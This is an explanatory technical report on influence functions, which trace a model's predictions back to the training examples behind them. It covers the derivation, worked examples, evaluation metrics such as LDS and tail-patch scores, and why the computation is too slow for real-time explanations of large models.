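# Influence functions: finding the training examples behind a prediction, and the cost of doing so in real time

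## What does it mean for a training example to influence a prediction?

An influence function estimates how much one training example affected a particular prediction of a machine-learning model. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s and early 1980s to find data points that distort a regression line. Machine-learning researchers took it up in earnest in 2017 and now use it to trace a neural network's outputs back to the training data behind them. On large models, the calculation is usually too slow to run while someone waits for the answer, and researchers have since done a good deal of work to speed it up.

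When a classifier mislabels a handwritten 7 as a 1, the training images that contributed to the error can include other 7s. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) trained a simple classifier to tell 1s from 7s and looked at the training images that counted against the right answer for one test image of a 7. Many of them were labeled 7. The classifier treated these 7s as very unlike the test image, so including them in the training set lowered the probability it gave to the correct label. A search for training images that resemble the test image would not have identified them as harmful.

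An explanation by training data describes what the prediction would have been for the same input if a certain example had never been in the training set. More familiar explanations keep the model fixed and vary the input to find which parts of it, such as pixels or words, mattered most.

Another of Koh and Liang's cases shows why one might want this. They trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The original data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not, so three of the remaining four had returned, and the model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. The cause was hard to see from the model's weights, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one marking a patient as a child. But when Koh and Liang scored each training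 patient's influence on the prediction for one misclassified child, the four children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient. Because this fault was planted in a small, simple model, the case illustrates what a good answer looks like but is little evidence of how often to expect one.

### The leave-one-out effect

A model here is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Koh and Liang's classifier for the ten digits had 7,840 of them; large language models have billions. The loss measures how bad the model's prediction is on one example. A common choice is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. A probability of 0.9 then gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss over the training set. The query is the prediction to be explained.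 For a language model, it is usually the log-probability of a given response.

Now remove training example $i$, train again from the start, and compare the loss on the query $q$ before and after:

$$\Delta_i(q) = L(q;\theta_{-i}) - L(q;\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the parameters after training on all the examples, and $\theta_{-i}$ is the parameters after training without example $i$. This difference is called the leave-one-out effect. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022), a survey of the field, uses the same form. A positive difference means the query's loss is higher without the example, so the example was helpful, and a negative difference means the example was harmful. Some papers call helpful examples proponents and harmful ones opponents.

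From here on, a positive score means a helpful example. Papers differ on this, so it is easy to read a ranking upside down. Koh and Liang's basic score measures how the loss changes when an example gets slightly more weight in training, which is the opposite of removing it, so their helpful examples have negative scores. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) keeps that convention. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) writes the influence formula without the minus sign and applies it to any output of the model. That output can be the loss or a quantity that rises as the prediction improves, so the meaning of a positive score depends on which one is used.

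Whether a training image is "helpful" also depends on the label in the query. For the 7 that the classifier called a 1, the images that caused the mistake are harmful if the query uses the loss on the label "7", but helpful if it uses the loss on "1", because they helped produce that answer.

Influence functions estimate $\Delta_i$ without retraining, using gradients and the Hessian. An example's gradient has one entry per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss on that example would rise if the parameter increased slightly. When two examples have gradients pointing the same way, a training step that lowers the loss on one tends to lower it on the other. The Hessian describes how these slopes change, averaged over the training set, as the parameters move. The trained parameters are like a ball resting at the bottom of a valley with steep sides and a long, nearly flat floor. Removing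 an example gives them a small push. They hardly move against the steep sides, because the loss on the remaining examples would climb quickly, but the same push moves them a long way along the floor. Koh and Liang describe this as the "resistance" of the other training points. The Hessian measures that resistance, and an influence function uses its inverse to calculate how far the push moves the parameters.

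The leave-one-out effect is a narrow notion of influence. If a training set contains the same photograph twice, deleting either copy may change almost nothing, so both get a score near zero even though the pair mattered. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that a group of related examples generally has a larger effect than the sum of its members' separate effects. Influential examples also don't always look relevant. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) traced the factual answers of an eight-billion-parameter language model. A classical keyword search was better than their gradient method at finding passages that state the fact, but the gradient method's passages changed the model's answer more. Some of those passages only mentioned the right names or the right kind of relation.

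### Why not just retrain?

Measuring the influence of every example by removing it and retraining the model takes one training run per example. A training set of a million examples needs a million runs, plus the original. At an hour each on one machine, that is about 114 years. The language model that Chang and colleagues studied was trained on 365 million passages, and training such a model even once is expensive.

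Retraining once per example is also not enough, because modern training involves chance, in the starting parameters and in the order of the data. Two runs on identical data therefore give somewhat different predictions, and that difference can easily hide the effect of deleting one example. Averaging over repeated runs helps, but Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that the number of runs grows with the inverse square of the acceptable error, so halving the error takes four times as many models for every example.

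Statisticians first studied this question on data sets small enough to make it manageable. Hampel's paper *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974) studied essentially the first derivative of a statistical estimate with respect to the data, to see how sensitive the estimate is to small disturbances. In *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression* (1980), Cook and Weisberg warned that a few cases can strongly sway a least-squares fit, which may then reflect the peculiarities of those cases more than the overall pattern. One of their examples had 24 cases and ten parameters. Koh and Liang cite Cook and Weisberg's book *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982) as the source of the formula they applied to machine learning. Koh and Liang mainly added a way to compute the formula for models with far more parameters,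 along with some evidence that it still works when its assumptions fail.

Influence functions are one kind of training data attribution method. Park and colleagues define such a method as any function that takes a query and a training set and returns one score per training example. Some methods rely on retraining. The datamodels method, for example, trains thousands of models on random subsets of the data, then fits a linear regression that predicts the query's outcome from which examples were present. Other methods use gradients. TracIn measures how well the gradients of the query and each training example agree at several points saved during training, and adds up the results. An influence function uses only the final parameters, corrects for curvature, and is designed to estimate the leave-one-out effect.

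### How to tell whether an estimate is any good

The most direct way to check influence estimates is leave-one-out retraining, which means removing one training example at a time, retraining the model, and comparing the actual change in the query's loss with the estimate. Koh and Liang did this for a misclassified digit. For logistic regression, a simple classifier, the predicted and actual changes matched closely across the 500 training images with the largest scores. For a small neural network, the correlation was 0.86 across the top 100 images. But testing only the top 100 would miss an important example that the method wrongly scored near zero. Koh and Liang also continued training the neural network from its existing parameters, which avoids much of the chance variation that retraining from scratch would introduce. On a large network, that variation and the computation required together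 make the test hard to run at all.

Park and colleagues proposed the linear datamodeling score, or LDS, which removes many examples at once. It works like this:

1. Draw random subsets of the training set, each containing a fixed fraction of it, often half.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output on the query.
3. Predict each output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in that subset.
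4. Compute the Spearman correlation between predictions and outputs, which compares only their rank orders, and average over queries.

When helpful examples get positive scores, a larger sum predicts a lower loss, so we use the query's log-probability as the output. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a useless one about 0. Park and colleagues found that 100 to 500 trained models are enough for a stable estimate, which is far fewer than one model per training example but still too many to train for a large language model.

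LDS has become the standard yardstick, but the raw number needs care. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that chance variation in training drags it towards zero, however good the method. If $\lambda$ is the variance due to chance divided by the variance due to the choice of subset, and the evaluator averages $R$ training runs per subset, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation shrinks by a factor of

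$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

The estimated $\lambda$ for a typical query is 3.43 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and 0.19 on QNLI, a language task. With the usual five runs per subset, scores that tracked the noise-free outputs perfectly would reach about 0.77 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.98 on QNLI. So one can compare two methods on the same benchmark, but a score of 0.4 may mean quite different things on different data sets.

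LDS also assumes that the effects of training examples add up. In one case from *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026), a model that predicted each subset's result directly had a rank correlation of 0.738 with the true results, while the LDS of its scores was 0.386. A low LDS can therefore mean that no sum of separate scores would do well. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) describes a related problem with face photographs. If more than half the faces have glasses, removing half the data still leaves many that do, and the effect on the model may appear only after a great many removals. LDS also compares only ranks, so a method can score high while being wrong about the size of every effect. Perhaps more important for someone who wants an explanation, LDS tests sums over thousands of examples, but that person will see five or ten.

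Chang and colleagues chose the tail-patch score because they could run it on a full-size language model. They give the finished model one extra training step on a single example that the attribution method ranked highly, and measure how much the probability of the query's answer rises. They average this rise over the top ten examples and over all queries. *LoRIF* (2026) trains on the top examples together as one batch, so scores from the two papers are not directly comparable. Neither version requires retraining the model.

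The tail-patch score measures the effect of adding an example, while leave-one-out measures the effect of removing one. These can differ because an example that the model has already learned thoroughly has a small gradient, so another step on it does little, even if the model would have been worse without it. The score can also be computed for examples that weren't in the training set. In one experiment, Chang and colleagues retrieved sentences from a Wikipedia collection, though the model had trained on a separate corpus of web text. The score also doesn't cover harmful examples or anything below the top of the list.

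Some evidence suggests that the tail-patch score still tracks the effect of retraining. *LoRIF* finds that methods with a higher LDS also have higher tail-patch scores. The relationship is nearly linear, except for one method that compares the model's internal representations instead of gradients. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) checks the score by deleting the top-ranked examples and retraining in full, and concludes that it is a sound substitute. Both checks had to use models small enough to retrain, so applying their results to the largest models is a reasonable extrapolation, but still an extrapolation.

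Latency is the time between asking for an explanation and receiving it. In this report, "real time" means a latency of seconds, short enough that the user is still waiting. Latency excludes preparation done once, before anyone asks, though that preparation still takes computing time. Published timings often measure something other than latency. For example, Park and colleagues report the minutes each method takes to run on a single graphics processor, which is a fair way to compare total computation but does not show how long one new query would take.

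## How does an influence function estimate the effect of removing a training example?

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect by treating removal as a gradual change. If we lowered one example's weight in the training loss from its full value to zero, retraining at every setting, the trained parameters would trace a path from $\theta$, with the example fully included, to $\theta_{-i}$, with it removed. We can use calculus to find the direction and speed of that path at its starting point without any retraining. The influence function then estimates $\theta_{-i}$ by assuming the parameters keep moving in that direction at that speed until the weight reaches zero.

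### The derivation

Training on $n$ examples $z_1,\dots,z_n$ minimizes their average loss, so each example has a weight of $1/n$. Give example $i$ some extra weight $\varepsilon$, and let $\theta_\varepsilon$ be the parameters that training would then find:

$$\theta_\varepsilon=\arg\min_{t}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}L(z_j;t)+\varepsilon L(z_i;t)\right]$$

Here $t$ stands for any candidate setting of the parameters. With $\varepsilon=0$ we get the original $\theta$. With $\varepsilon=-1/n$ the extra weight cancels the example's own weight, and we get $\theta_{-i}$. (The remaining weights no longer add up to 1, but multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't move its minimum.)

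At a minimum, the slope is zero in every direction. If $R$ is the average training loss and $\nabla$ means "the gradient of", then

$$\nabla R(\theta_\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\,\nabla L(z_i;\theta_\varepsilon)=0$$

This holds for every small $\varepsilon$, so the left side stays at zero as $\varepsilon$ changes. Its derivative with respect to $\varepsilon$ must therefore be zero too:

$$\left[\nabla^2R(\theta_\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\,\nabla^2L(z_i;\theta_\varepsilon)\right]\frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}+\nabla L(z_i;\theta_\varepsilon)=0$$

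At $\varepsilon=0$ the second term in the brackets disappears, and the first is the Hessian $H$ of the average training loss. Writing $g_i$ for the gradient of example $i$'s loss at the trained parameters, we can solve for the movement:

$$\frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0}=-H^{-1}g_i$$

This step uses the implicit function theorem. In *Influence functions and regularity tangents for efficient active learning*, Eaton (2024) suggests "extremum sensitivity formula" as a better name, because the theorem describes how sensitive a function's minimum is to changes in the function.

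The extra weight affects the query's loss only by moving the parameters. By the chain rule, the rate at which that loss changes is the query's gradient $g_q$ multiplied by the movement, or $-g_q^\top H^{-1}g_i$. To estimate the effect of removal, we multiply this rate by $\varepsilon=-1/n$, and the two minus signs cancel:

$$\Delta_i(q)\approx\frac{1}{n}\,g_q^\top H^{-1}g_i$$

A positive value again marks a helpful example. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) derives the same expression and then drops the $1/n$, which is the same for every training example and so doesn't affect the ranking. The $1/n$ is still needed to predict the size of the change.

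### What each factor does

The training example's gradient $g_i$ measures how that example's loss changes with the parameters. At the minimum, the gradients of all the examples sum to zero. Removing an example takes its gradient out of the sum, and the parameters move until the remaining gradients sum to zero again. If the model fits an example almost perfectly, that example's gradient is close to zero, and so is its score for every query.

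The inverse Hessian converts the removed example's missing pull into a movement of the parameters by dividing the pull in each direction by the curvature of the training loss in that direction. The same pull therefore moves the parameters further where the training loss is flatter. The query's gradient $g_q$ then determines the estimated effect of that movement on the query's loss. Even a large movement has no estimated effect if the query's loss has no slope in that direction.

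One can see all three at work by splitting the score into separate directions. Let $v_k$ be the eigenvectors of the Hessian, which are perpendicular directions in parameter space, and let $\lambda_k$ be the curvature along each. Then

$$\Delta_i(q)\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_k\frac{(g_q\cdot v_k)(g_i\cdot v_k)}{\lambda_k}$$

Each term is positive if the two gradients point the same way along that direction and negative if they point opposite ways. The same agreement contributes 10,000 times as much to the score along a direction with curvature 0.01 as along one with curvature 100. The flattest directions can therefore dominate the score, and a small error in their curvature distorts it most.

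### What the derivation assumes

The derivation assumes that the gradient of the training loss is zero, as it is at a minimum. People usually stop training a neural network before it reaches one, so the average gradient is not quite zero and further training would move the parameters even if the weight on example $i$ stayed the same. Koh and Liang show that the formula can still be interpreted near a minimum by considering a single step of Newton's method, which fits a bowl-shaped (quadratic) approximation to the loss and moves to its lowest point. This step is the sum of a part that is the same for every training example and a part due to the extra weight on example $i$. The influence formula approximates the second part.

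The loss must also have second derivatives, or there is no Hessian, though this problem is sometimes easy to work around. Koh and Liang tested a support vector machine, a classifier whose loss falls in a straight line to zero and then stays there. The second derivative is zero on both sides of the corner, so it doesn't show how close an example is to the corner, and the influence estimates were much too large. They then calculated influence using a slightly rounded version of the loss, without changing the trained model. The correlation between estimated and actual changes was 0.95 for the 100 most influential training images.

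Strict convexity is harder to do without. It means the loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Koh and Liang also assume that the Hessian there is positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upward in every direction. If the loss is flat in some direction, the formula divides by zero. If it curves downward, the formula divides by a negative number, which gives that direction's contribution the wrong sign. Sindlinger and colleagues note that neural networks usually break these assumptions. The common remedy is damping, which adds a small positive number $\lambda$ to the Hessian's diagonal. Enough damping makes every curvature positive, but the calculation then describes a slightly different loss that also penalizes moving away from the trained parameters.

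Finally, removing the example must be a small change. The formula is exact for an infinitesimal change in the example's weight, but removal takes away its entire weight of $1/n$. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019), Koh, Liang and two co-authors argue that removing one example from a large training set is a small enough change for the approximation to work well. This reasoning gives less support for adding up scores to estimate the effect of removing, say, a tenth of the data.

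### An example with four numbers

Suppose the training set is the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the model has a single parameter $\theta$, its estimate of a typical value. The loss on a number $x$ is half the squared error, $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$. The average loss is lowest at the mean, so the trained model has $\theta=4$. The gradient for each number is $\theta-x$, which gives 3, 2, 1 and −6. These add up to zero because the average loss is at its minimum. The second derivative is 1 for every number, so the Hessian is 1.

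Now remove the 10. The estimated movement is

$$\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}g_i=\frac{1}{4}\times1\times(-6)=-1.5$$

which takes the fit from 4 to 2.5. The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the real movement is −2 and the estimate covers only three quarters of it.

We estimate the change in a query's loss by multiplying −1.5 by the query's gradient. The table shows the result with each of the four numbers as the query.

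| Query | Loss at the original fit, 4 | Loss after removing 10, at 2 | True change | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 | −4.0 | −4.5 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 | −3.0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| 10 | 18.0 | 32.0 | +14.0 | +9.0 |

For the query at 1, removing the 10 lowers the loss by about as much as the formula predicts. The 10 was harmful because it pulled the fit away from 1. The accuracy of the estimate is partly luck, since two errors partly cancel. The formula underestimates how far the fit moves, which makes the predicted improvement too small. It also extends the query's loss in a straight line, although the real loss flattens out as the fit gets closer to 1, and this makes the predicted improvement too large.

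The estimate fails for the query at 3. As the fit moves from 4 to 3, the loss falls from 0.5 to zero, then climbs back to 0.5 as the fit continues to 2. The formula extends the initial downward slope and gives a final loss of −1, which is impossible for a squared error. Correcting the length of the movement would make the estimate worse, since a straight line over the full distance would end at −1.5. Hammoudeh and Lowd use the term linearization error for error caused by using only first derivatives. It is most serious for a query that the model already predicts nearly perfectly, because the fit doesn't have to move far to pass the minimum of the query's loss.

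Eaton points out that the score stays the same if the query and the training example swap places. In this example, the estimated effect of removing 10 on the loss at 1 is −4.5, and so is the estimated effect of removing 1 on the loss at 10. Retraining doesn't have this symmetry, and the true effects are −4.0 for removing 10 and −5.5 for removing 1.

When the query is the training example itself, the score is called self-influence. It is never negative if the Hessian is positive definite, because removing an example should not make the model fit it better. Koh and Liang used self-influence to find mislabeled examples. They flipped the labels of a random 10% of a spam filter's 4,147 training emails, then simulated a person checking the emails in order of self-influence. The simulated person repaired the data with fewer checks this way than by checking in random order or starting with the highest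 training losses.

### Why the estimated movement is too short

The error is easy to calculate for a mean. Removing $x_i$ changes the mean by exactly $(\theta-x_i)/(n-1)$, while the influence estimate is $(\theta-x_i)/n$, so the true change is $n/(n-1)$ times the estimate. With four numbers this factor is 4/3, so an estimate of −1.5 corresponds to a true change of −2. With a thousand numbers the estimate is only 0.1% too small.

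The error comes from the term we dropped from the brackets when we set $\varepsilon$ to zero. The 10 pulled on the fit and also contributed a quarter of the curvature, so the loss is flatter without it and the parameter moves further. The influence formula keeps the old Hessian, but a Newton step on the remaining data uses the new one, which is ¾ here, and gives the correct change of $-1.5/0.75 = -2$. One Newton step is exact whenever the loss is quadratic, as in ordinary linear regression.

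In linear regression the correction depends on the example. If $x_i$ is the vector of input features for example $i$, the exact movement is

$$\theta_{-i}-\theta=\frac{1}{1-h_i}\cdot\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}g_i,\qquad h_i=x_i^\top\Big(\sum_j x_jx_j^\top\Big)^{-1}x_i$$

$h_i$ is the example's leverage. It lies between 0 and 1 and is large when the example's inputs are unusual compared with the rest. A mean is the special case in which every input is 1, so every leverage is $1/n$ and the correction is again $n/(n-1)$. The leverages add up to the number of parameters $d$ (provided no feature is redundant), so the average leverage is $d/n$. In Cook and Weisberg's data set of 24 cases and ten parameters, the average is about 0.42, and the correction factor for an example with that leverage is 1.7.

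When the factor differs between examples, the error can change the ranking of the estimates as well as their sizes. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) apply a version of the leverage correction to logistic regression, where it is no longer exact. They trained classifiers on five data sets of images, emails and sounds, removed groups of 0.1% to 5% of the training examples, and retrained. The uncorrected estimates were usually too small, while the corrected ones were mostly close to the true values. The uncorrected estimates were still often in the right order, which Rubinstein and Hopkins attribute to the factors being similar for most examples. On a data set of cats and dogs, however, the uncorrected estimates also ranked the removed groups incorrectly. That classifier had 2,048 parameters and 9,600 training images, so it was far from the easy case of few parameters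 and a lot of data.

In a companion paper, *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025), Rubinstein and Hopkins work out how these errors grow. They study logistic regression on random, normally distributed inputs, with $d$ much smaller than $\sqrt n$. When one random example is removed, the error of a Newton step is about $d/n^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The gap between the Newton step and the influence estimate is about $d^{3/2}/n^2$, larger by a factor of $\sqrt d$. Removing an example moves the parameters by roughly $\sqrt d/n$, so the influence estimate's relative error is roughly $d/n$, the same ratio as the average leverage in linear regression. This is a useful rule of thumb for simple models, but it can't be applied directly to neural networks, which often have more parameters than training examples.

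Newton steps are more accurate than influence functions, but people still use influence functions because they take less computation. A Newton step needs a new inverse Hessian for every example or group removed, while an influence function uses the same inverse for all of them. The leverage correction is a compromise that takes little computation for models such as linear and logistic regression, in which each example adds only a simple term to the Hessian.

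### How influence differs from similarity

A simpler way to explain a prediction is to show the training examples that look most like the query. Koh and Liang use logistic regression to show how influence differs from this. Suppose there are two labels, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to an example's correct label:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-y\,\theta^\top x)}$$

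The loss is $-\log p$, and its gradient works out to $-(1-p)\,y\,x$. Putting this into the influence formula gives

$$\Delta_i(q)\approx\frac{1}{n}\;y_q\,y_i\,(1-p_q)(1-p_i)\;x_q^\top H^{-1}x_i,\qquad H=\frac{1}{n}\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)\,x_jx_j^\top$$

The product $y_qy_i$ is +1 if the query and the training example have the same label and −1 if they don't. The factor $1-p_q$ is the same for every training example, so it doesn't affect the ranking. A nearest-neighbor search would rank by $x_q\cdot x_i$ alone, at least when all the input vectors have the same length. Ranking by influence differs from nearest-neighbor search in two ways.

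The factor $1-p_i$ gives more weight to training examples that the model gets wrong. If the model gives one example's correct label a probability of 0.99 and another's a probability of 0.2, the second counts 80 times as much, other things being equal. Outliers and wrongly labeled examples can therefore have a large influence, while typical examples have almost none. When Koh and Liang left this factor out, many training images that should have scored close to zero got high scores.

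The inverse Hessian also changes what counts as similar. In logistic regression, the Hessian measures how much the training inputs vary in each direction, with more weight on inputs about which the model is unsure. If the other examples hardly vary in some direction, they barely constrain the model's parameters in that direction, so a feature shared by the query and one training example counts for more when few other examples have it. Of the four children in Koh and Liang's hospital data, the one who had not returned to hospital came out as strongly helpful for the misclassified child, and the three who had returned came out as strongly harmful. Much of this is probably because hardly any other patient provided evidence about how the model should treat a child.

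The inverse Hessian can even reverse the sign of the inner product. Take a training example $(1,\,0.2)$ and a query $(1,\,-0.2)$ with the same label. Their ordinary inner product is $1-0.04=0.96$, so they look similar. Suppose the curvature is 1 along the first feature and 0.01 along the second, which rarely varies. Dividing each term by its curvature gives $1-0.04/0.01=-3$. The small difference in the second feature now outweighs the agreement in the first, so the training example is harmful to the query even though they share a label.

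Koh and Liang found that without the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 came out as helpful for a test image of a 7, and every training image of a 1 came out as harmful. This happened because pixel values are never negative, so the inner product of two images can't be negative either. Some of the 7s came out as harmful only when the calculation included the inverse Hessian.

How much influence differs from similarity also depends on the model. Koh and Liang trained two classifiers to tell dogs from fish, with 900 training images of each. One was a support vector machine that compared images pixel by pixel. For a test image of a fish, its most influential examples were mostly the images closest in pixels, with nearby fish mostly helpful and nearby dogs mostly harmful. The other was a large pretrained image network with only its last layer retrained, which amounts to logistic regression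 on the network's internal features. Its influence scores were much less related to pixel distance, and some of the training images that most helped it recognize the fish were dogs. Both models classified the test image correctly, so their predictions alone would not have revealed this difference in how they used the training data.

### The 2017 retraining test

For their leave-one-out test on a misclassified digit, Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression model on 55,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They solved for $H^{-1}g_q$ essentially exactly with an iterative solver called conjugate gradients, so any mismatch would come from the influence approximation. They found a close match for the 500 images with the largest scores, as expected for a model that satisfies the assumptions of the derivation.

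Koh and Liang also ran a harder test on a convolutional network, a type of neural network for images. The network had 2,616 parameters, and they trained it on a tenth of the images for 500,000 steps. It had not converged, since another 500,000 steps lowered its training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. Its Hessian was not positive definite, so they added damping of 0.01. The correlation was still 0.86 for the top 100 images, which suggests that the formula can be useful when the assumptions fail, at least on a network this small.

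A high correlation does not show that the estimates are the right size, since estimates that were all exactly half the true value would also have a correlation of 1. The comparison also favored the estimates somewhat because retraining continued from the existing parameters instead of starting from scratch, and the formula describes changes close to those parameters. Bae and colleagues repeated this kind of comparison in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022). Influence estimates again agreed well with retraining for logistic regression, but poorly for multilayer perceptrons, which are among the simplest neural networks.

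## Why is the calculation too slow for an explanation in real time?

Influence functions avoid retraining, but explaining a single prediction from a large model can still take as much computation as training the model did. Koh and Liang's digit classifier was small enough that a modern chip could form and invert its Hessian in a fraction of a second. The Hessian of a model with billions of parameters is too large for any computer to store, and the calculation also requires a separate gradient for every training example.

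### The four costs

In the influence formula, $\frac{1}{n}g_q^\top H^{-1}g_i$, the query's gradient $g_q$ takes about as much work to compute as one training step on a single example. Computing the inverse Hessian $H^{-1}$ and the training gradients $g_i$ takes nearly all the time.

Forming the Hessian for $n$ examples and $p$ parameters takes on the order of $np^2$ operations, because it means adding up $n$ tables of second derivatives, each $p\times p$. Inverting it takes on the order of $p^3$. Neither step involves the query, so one could do both once and reuse the result for every prediction. But doubling the number of parameters makes the inversion eight times as much work, which rules it out for large models.

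The formula only needs the inverse multiplied by a gradient, though, not the whole inverse. A computer can estimate this inverse-Hessian-vector product by starting with a guess, multiplying it by the Hessian, using the result to improve the guess, and repeating. Multiplying a vector by one example's Hessian takes about as long as computing that example's gradient, and doesn't require forming the matrix. Koh and Liang solve for one vector per query, $s_q=H^{-1}g_q$, where $g_q$ is the query's gradient, and then take the inner product of $s_q$ with each training gradient. Solving for $H^{-1}g_i$ for each training example instead would only have to be done once, but a training set of a million examples would need a million solutions. Even one solution may need thousands of steps, each taking about as long as computing a gradient, according to *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with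 Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023).

The inner products also need a gradient for every training example. These gradients don't depend on the query, but they are so large that people usually recompute them for each query instead of storing them. Cheng, Bae and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* that this makes one query take slightly more computation than pretraining the model. Pretraining also processes every example, but it needs only the sum of the gradients in each batch, which is a little easier to compute than each gradient separately. The search through the training set can take most of the time in smaller models too. In *FASTIF*, Guo, Rajani and colleagues (2020) needed over two hours per query with 14.7 million trainable parameters and about 390,000 examples, although the inverse-Hessian-vector product usually took only minutes.

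If the gradients are stored, they only have to be computed once, but the disks cost money, and the computer has to read the gradients back for every query.

### A model with 7 billion parameters

Suppose a model has 7 billion parameters and a million training examples of 1,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). Each number takes two bytes to store. An accelerator, a chip designed for this kind of arithmetic, sustains $4\times10^{14}$ operations per second, and data can be read from the disks at 10 gigabytes per second.

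| Cost | When it arises | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming and inverting the Hessian | Once per model and training set | $4.9\times10^{19}$ entries, or 98 exabytes | 27 million years on one accelerator |
| Solving for $s_q$ | Every query | 5,000 steps, using one example each | 9 minutes on one accelerator |
| Computing the training gradients | Every query, or once with storage | $4.2\times10^{19}$ operations | 29 hours on one accelerator |
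| Storing and reading the training gradients | Storage once, reading for every query | 14 petabytes | 16 days to read |

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters, which gives $(7\times10^9)^2$ entries. Inverting it takes about $(7\times10^9)^3$, or $3.4\times10^{29}$, operations.

For the gradients, a common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token: two for running the model forward and four for working back through it. One example therefore takes

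$$6\times(7\times10^9)\times1{,}000=4.2\times10^{13}$$

operations, or about a tenth of a second, and a million examples take 29 hours.

The nine-minute estimate for $s_q$ is rough because the 5,000 steps come from Koh and Liang's digit classifier, and a large language model may well need more. Koh and Liang also repeated the procedure ten times and averaged the results, which would take about an hour and a half here. A single run gave noisier estimates but still identified the most influential images.

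Each gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so it takes up 14 gigabytes, as much as the model itself. Reading a million of them from disk takes over ten times as long as computing them again on one accelerator. Storing the gradients therefore saves time only if they are much smaller. To read them all in one second at this speed, we would have to shrink each one to 10 kilobytes, or about 5,000 numbers. Pretraining sets are also far larger than a million examples. For 60 billion training sequences, Cheng and colleagues estimate that the gradients would need about a petabyte of storage, even if each were cut to 16,384 numbers of one byte each. Reading a petabyte would take 28 hours in our example.

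Using more accelerators shortens the wait. Finishing the training gradients in one second would take

$$\frac{4.2\times10^{19}}{4\times10^{14}}=105{,}000$$

accelerators, each handling nine or ten examples. This assumes that dividing up the work and collecting the results takes no time. If the user can wait ten seconds, 10,500 are enough.

Extra accelerators help less with $s_q$, because each step needs the result of the previous one. To fit 5,000 steps into a second, each step would have to take 0.2 milliseconds, compared with about 100 milliseconds on one accelerator. Several accelerators can split the work of a step, and the ten repeats can run at the same time, but the steps within each run still have to happen in order.

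### Throughput and latency

A system can have high throughput, answering many queries per hour, and still have high latency, keeping each user waiting a long time. The difference matters here because many queries can share one pass over the training data. Once a training example's gradient is in memory, the computer can compare it with fifty queries in little more time than it takes for one. Grosse and colleagues shared each pass among dozens of queries to study language models with up to 52 billion parameters, but they could still search only a fraction of the pretraining data.

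In our example, fifty queries sharing the 29-hour pass would average 35 minutes of computing each, but all fifty answers would arrive after 29 hours, because the most influential example might be the last one checked. Whoever asked first might also have to wait for the batch to fill up. A batch of 105,000 queries would lower the average to one second, but everyone would still wait 29 hours.

Timings in *LoRIF* show the same problem when the gradients are already on disk. An earlier method with compressed gradients took 211 seconds to answer 1,000 queries over 233,000 training examples. *LoRIF* attributes 96% of that time to loading the gradients. A single query would need to load them all too, so it would take more than three minutes, even though the average across the 1,000 queries is about a fifth of a second.

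### How long can people wait?

Some uses require an answer while a person waits. *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* (Teso et al., 2021) describes a system that helps an annotator correct mislabeled data as new examples arrive. Suppose a new image is labeled "1", but the model gives "7" a much higher probability. The system uses an influence function to find the training image that contributes most to this disagreement, and shows the annotator both images. The annotator can then correct the new label or, if it is right, check whether the older image is mislabeled. Correcting the older label improves the model's later predictions. In experiments with 20% of the labels deliberately corrupted, this approach cleaned 33% to 80% more examples than two alternatives, one of which showed the annotator only the new example.

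Teso and colleagues don't set a limit in seconds, but their experiments suggest how long a wait an annotator could tolerate. The system requested help between 21 and 58 times, depending on the data set. The total wait would be less than ten minutes if each request took ten seconds, but about two to five days if each took two hours.

Label cleaning also means repeating some of the one-time computations. In these experiments, the classifier was retrained from scratch after each new example, so a Hessian or gradients from the previous round would have been out of date. Retraining was practical because the models were small and started with only 100 to 500 training examples. With a 7-billion-parameter model, recomputing the stored gradients after every correction would remove the benefit of storing them.

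Explanations for users of a deployed chatbot must arrive similarly quickly, but the model at least stays fixed between queries. The Allen Institute for AI offers a tool that shows users where parts of a response appear word for word in the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tool's main steps took an average of 4.46 seconds across 98 conversations. The responses averaged 458 tokens, and the search ran on a server with no accelerators and covered 4.6 trillion tokens of training text.

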